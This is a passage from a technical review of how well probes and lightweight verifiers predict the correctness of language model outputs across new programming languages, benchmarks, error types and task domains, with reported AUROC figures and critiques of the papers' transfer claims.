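Confidence transferred best because it requires no training. The ordinary probe had the highest score for program correctness in familiar languages, but on gpt-oss programs in a new language it did no better than confidence. The value probe was the most robust predictor of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, beating the best method without a causal search by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). On gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead.

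To check whether six numbers transfer better than thousands only because they leave less room for overfitting, the researchers also tested random sets of six directions. These scored 0.48 to 0.61 on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions, so the choice of directions mattered. But at the gpt-oss layers where the swap changed the verdict as intended over 90% of the time, the value probe was no better than a random one, which shows that a part of the hidden state can control a verdict without indicating whether it is right.

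The signal that carried over was mostly information about which problems the model fails on. In a new language, the within-question AUROC for program correctness was only 0.58 to 0.64 across methods and models, while the pooled AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe at the end of the problem, before any code existed, scored 0.891 in familiar languages, and the same kind of probe scored 0.886 after the model had read the finished program.

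The gpt-oss probe did have a substantial within-question signal in familiar languages, with an AUROC of 0.772. In a new language this fell to 0.609, which preserves 40% of the margin above chance, compared with 58% for the pooled AUROC. The probe's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same question therefore transferred less well than its ability to recognize hard problems.

### New benchmarks

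The researchers also tested how well predictors transfer between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so comparing a probe's score on the new benchmark with its original score can be misleading.

Qwen3-Coder's probe for program correctness, when trained on LiveCodeBench, scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.844 for the probe trained there and 0.815 for plain confidence. The paper calls transfer similarly strong in both directions, which overstates how well the ordinary probe transfers from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench.

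Probes for verdict correctness failed almost completely. The ordinary probe scored between 0.476 and 0.516 with both models and in both directions. The published rates for one of the three data splits suggest an explanation. About 80% of gpt-oss's LiveCodeBench programs passed, but the model accepted only 45%. Given its accuracy as a judge, this implies that 89% of its Yes verdicts were right but only 27% of its No verdicts were.

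Predicting that every Yes verdict is right and every No verdict is wrong would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.81 on LiveCodeBench, where the probe scored 0.829. On BigCodeBench, 59% of Yes verdicts and 64% of No verdicts were right, so the same rule would score about 0.47, close to the transferred probe's 0.478. The probe may have learned little more than which verdict the model was about to give, though the similar scores don't prove this.

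Agreement among several programs did not predict correctness any better. EigenScore measures how far apart the final hidden states of a model's programs for one problem are, on the theory that a model writes similar programs for a problem it can solve. Like confidence, it needs no correctness labels. But it scored 0.504 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and 0.518 for gpt-oss on BigCodeBench in predicting whether at least half of the programs for a problem would pass.

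### Leaving out one kind of error

Mistakes can also differ from those in the training data when the topic and format stay the same. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests this on arithmetic chains. A program generated 500 problems with two to four steps and exact solutions, then planted errors to make 900 more chains. After each error, it recalculated the later steps from the wrong value. For example, if a chain says that five $12 tickets cost $61 instead of $60, the next step subtracts a voucher from $61.

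The researchers ran four models in five settings: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and off. A linear probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every setting. They then trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth.

| Kind of error left out | Example | AUROC across the five settings |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 60 becomes 61 | 0.916 to 0.992 |
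| Wrong operator | 5 × 12 becomes 5 + 12 | 0.930 to 1.00 |
| Wrong unit | Hours in place of minutes | 1.00 |
| Wrong magnitude | 60 becomes 600 | 1.00 |
| Wrong percentage base | 30% becomes 70% | 0.987 to 1.00 |

The probe therefore doesn't need to be trained on a particular kind of error to detect it, and the paper concludes that it detects corruption in general. That is plausible, but the chains are very uniform. All 500 problems came from 12 templates, an average of about 42 per template. Grouping the split by problem changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, but it still allows problems that differ only in their numbers to fall on both sides.

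Some of the signal was also available without any reasoning by the model. A probe on the average of the initial lookup vectors across the whole prompt reached about 0.91. Those vectors contain no information from context, so the probe can effectively use only which tokens occur, not their order. It may be detecting unusual numbers. A probe on the last token's lookup vector scored 0.5, which the paper cites as evidence that the signal comes from the model's computation. But if every prompt ends in the same token, that vector is always the same, and the probe can only score 0.5.

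### Detecting a planted error is a different task

The probe detected planted errors almost perfectly, but its scores did not reliably distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. The researchers counted an error as harmful if the model's final answer was wrong with the error in place and right without it. Among chains with a planted error, the AUROC for this distinction was between 0.47 and 0.53 in all five settings, where 0.5 is chance.

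The two tasks require different information. Every chain in the second comparison contains an error, so a perfect detector gives them all a high score, and it was never trained to rank them. The answer depends on how the model responds to the error. Jia and Mu's probes could predict this because they were trained to. A detector's failure on the second comparison therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information.

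The near-chance scores are also imprecise. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but its percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, of which the models solved at most 27 when no error was planted. The paper counts a planted error as harmful only if the model solved the problem without it, so each setting has at most 27 harmful errors, and the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.07 or more. Problems that the model got wrong even without the planted error fall in the other group, so the score measures whether the error changed the outcome, which is narrower than whether the answer is wrong.

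Detecting errors did little to improve answers either. In 65 chains with Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers had the model redo the step before the one the probe flagged. This corrected 21 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong. It worked well for wrong units (seven corrected, one made wrong) and badly for percentage errors (two corrected, four made wrong). Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score corrected four answers and made one wrong.

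Turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode left detection almost unchanged but reduced accuracy on chains with planted errors from 27.9% to 1.2%. Its outputs averaged 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so many of them may have been unfinished.

A model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect than planted ones. When a program plants an error by changing 60 to 61, the new number contradicts the previous line, and the model would be unlikely to write such a contradiction itself. Cho and colleagues' detector similarly did worse on the model's own answers than on supplied ones.

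### LiLaVe: a verifier built from decision trees

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe called LiLaVe on the model's own complete solutions. The probe reads hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, 80 in all. A set of decision trees estimates the probability of a correct answer from each state, and LiLaVe averages the 80 estimates. Each training solution is labeled by whether its final answer is correct. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,000 training questions per dataset at each of five sampling temperatures, producing 5,000 chains per dataset.

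The researchers trained LiLaVe on three datasets and tested each version on all three:

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on linear equations | Tested on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Linear equations | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| MATH | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The LiLaVe paper describes the probe's transfer properties as excellent, but that fits only the version trained on GSM8K. The version trained on MATH was almost useless on linear equations, even though MATH covers more kinds of problem than GSM8K. Prompt format may partly explain this. The worked examples in the MATH prompt ended with a stock sentence after the answer, while the linear-equation prompt had no examples. Because LiLaVe reads only the last 16 tokens, the MATH version may have learned from endings very different from those in the linear-equation responses.

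Performance dropped much less when a different model wrote the solutions. The researchers had Llama read solutions by Phi-3.5-mini and scored them with the probe trained for Llama. The AUROC was at most 0.02 lower than with a probe trained on Phi's own hidden states, and on one dataset it was 0.04 higher.

Piotrowski and colleagues also compared LiLaVe with two 8-billion-parameter language models, each fine-tuned as a verifier on more than 250,000 examples. LiLaVe beat one on four of five datasets and the other on two. With the hidden states already stored, LiLaVe scored the GSM8K test solutions in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a large verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a data-center chip.

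But training on Llama's own solutions to similar questions helped LiLaVe. On GSM8K, the large verifiers scored 0.81 and 0.88. LiLaVe scored 0.86 when trained on GSM8K but only 0.72 when trained on MATH, so its advantage over a large verifier can disappear when the task changes.

Cutoffs also needed adjusting for each dataset. In one experiment, the model revised its answer only if LiLaVe's score was below a cutoff. The best cutoff ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across four datasets, and the researchers advise tuning it for each one. The choice mattered because revising every answer reduced accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. The range is only indirect evidence about whether a fixed cutoff carries over to other tasks, because some of the datasets had their own version of LiLaVe and the best cutoff also depends on how often revision helps. A direct test would set a cutoff on one task and count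 its errors on another, but no such test appears to exist for these probes.

### ReProbe: from mathematics to planning

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to less similar tasks in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*. An earlier version of the paper, *Reasoning with Confidence* (2025), describes the method in detail. Their probe, later named ReProbe, judges individual reasoning steps. It reads attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each of the last few tokens, and the model's scores for the most likely next tokens, so it isn't strictly a hidden-state probe. A transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters combines these features across each step.

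For training, Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems, with at most 256 tokens per solution. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was given the reference answer and labeled every step as right or wrong. In a second version, Qwen3-8B labeled its own steps. DeepSeek-R1 also labeled the test steps, and these labels agreed with human judgements on 87% to 99% of steps, depending on the dataset.

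The results use PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong steps that the probe flags). Its chance level is the share of all steps that are wrong, which ranged from 0.06 on GSM8K to 0.59 on a set of meeting-planning tasks. A score of 0.6 is therefore far above chance on GSM8K but about chance on the planning tasks.

On three planning datasets, both versions of ReProbe scored 0.74 to 0.80. The larger verifier that did best overall, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, scored 0.71 to 0.76. ReProbe also scored higher on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step trivia questions (0.39 to 0.40, against 0.33), but lower on science questions (0.36 to 0.40, against 0.43). The large verifier usually scored higher on mathematics. On GSM8K, it scored 0.70, while the two versions of ReProbe scored 0.59 and 0.62.

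ReProbe carried over to planning better than verifiers up to 810 times its size. The comparison favors it somewhat, since it was trained on Qwen3-8B's own solutions and the verifiers were not. Ni and colleagues report no probe trained on planning, so the scores don't show how much performance ReProbe lost in the move from mathematics. On the published paper's project page, they give an overall PR-AUC of 0.604 for ReProbe and 0.509 for a linear probe, so combining features over a step seems to matter.

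Better detection of wrong steps didn't always help the model choose better answers. On trip planning, Qwen3-8B succeeded 8.1% of the time. Choosing the best of five plans with ReProbe raised this to 9.4% with Qwen's labels and 17.2% with DeepSeek's. But choosing the plan with the fewest steps, which requires no probe, raised it to 23.4%.

### How large the losses are

The clearest way to measure transfer loss is to compare two probes on the same test data, one trained on that task and one trained on another. The table shows this comparison for the studies that report AUROC. For planted errors, it compares training on all five kinds of error with training on the other four kinds when testing on the fifth, and the score for the latter is the average over all five kinds.

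| Target and model | Change | Trained on the new task | Brought over | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, five settings | New kind of error | 0.991 to 0.997 | 0.968 to 0.996 | Up to 0.03 |
| Program correct, Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.03 |
| Program correct, Qwen3-Coder | New language | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.09 |
| Program correct, Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.15 |
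| Program correct, gpt-oss | New language | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.17 |
| Verdict correct, gpt-oss | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.35 |
| Final answer right, LiLaVe | GSM8K to MATH | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Final answer right, LiLaVe | MATH to GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Final answer right, LiLaVe | MATH to linear equations | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

A small loss can mean only that the new task has little signal for a probe to find, as with the move to BigCodeBench. The loss also depends on the direction of the move. LiLaVe lost 0.04 going from GSM8K to MATH, but 0.14 going from MATH to GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues also found a loss of about 0.04 when they moved a probe from MATH to the harder AIME questions, but one successful transfer is poor evidence that another will work.

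A small labeled sample from the new task can catch the worst failures. With 100 correct and 100 wrong chains, all for different questions, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.04. That is small enough to detect a drop from 0.93 to 0.53, but not to measure a loss of 0.04. The sample would also give a first estimate of how often the existing cutoff accepts a wrong answer.
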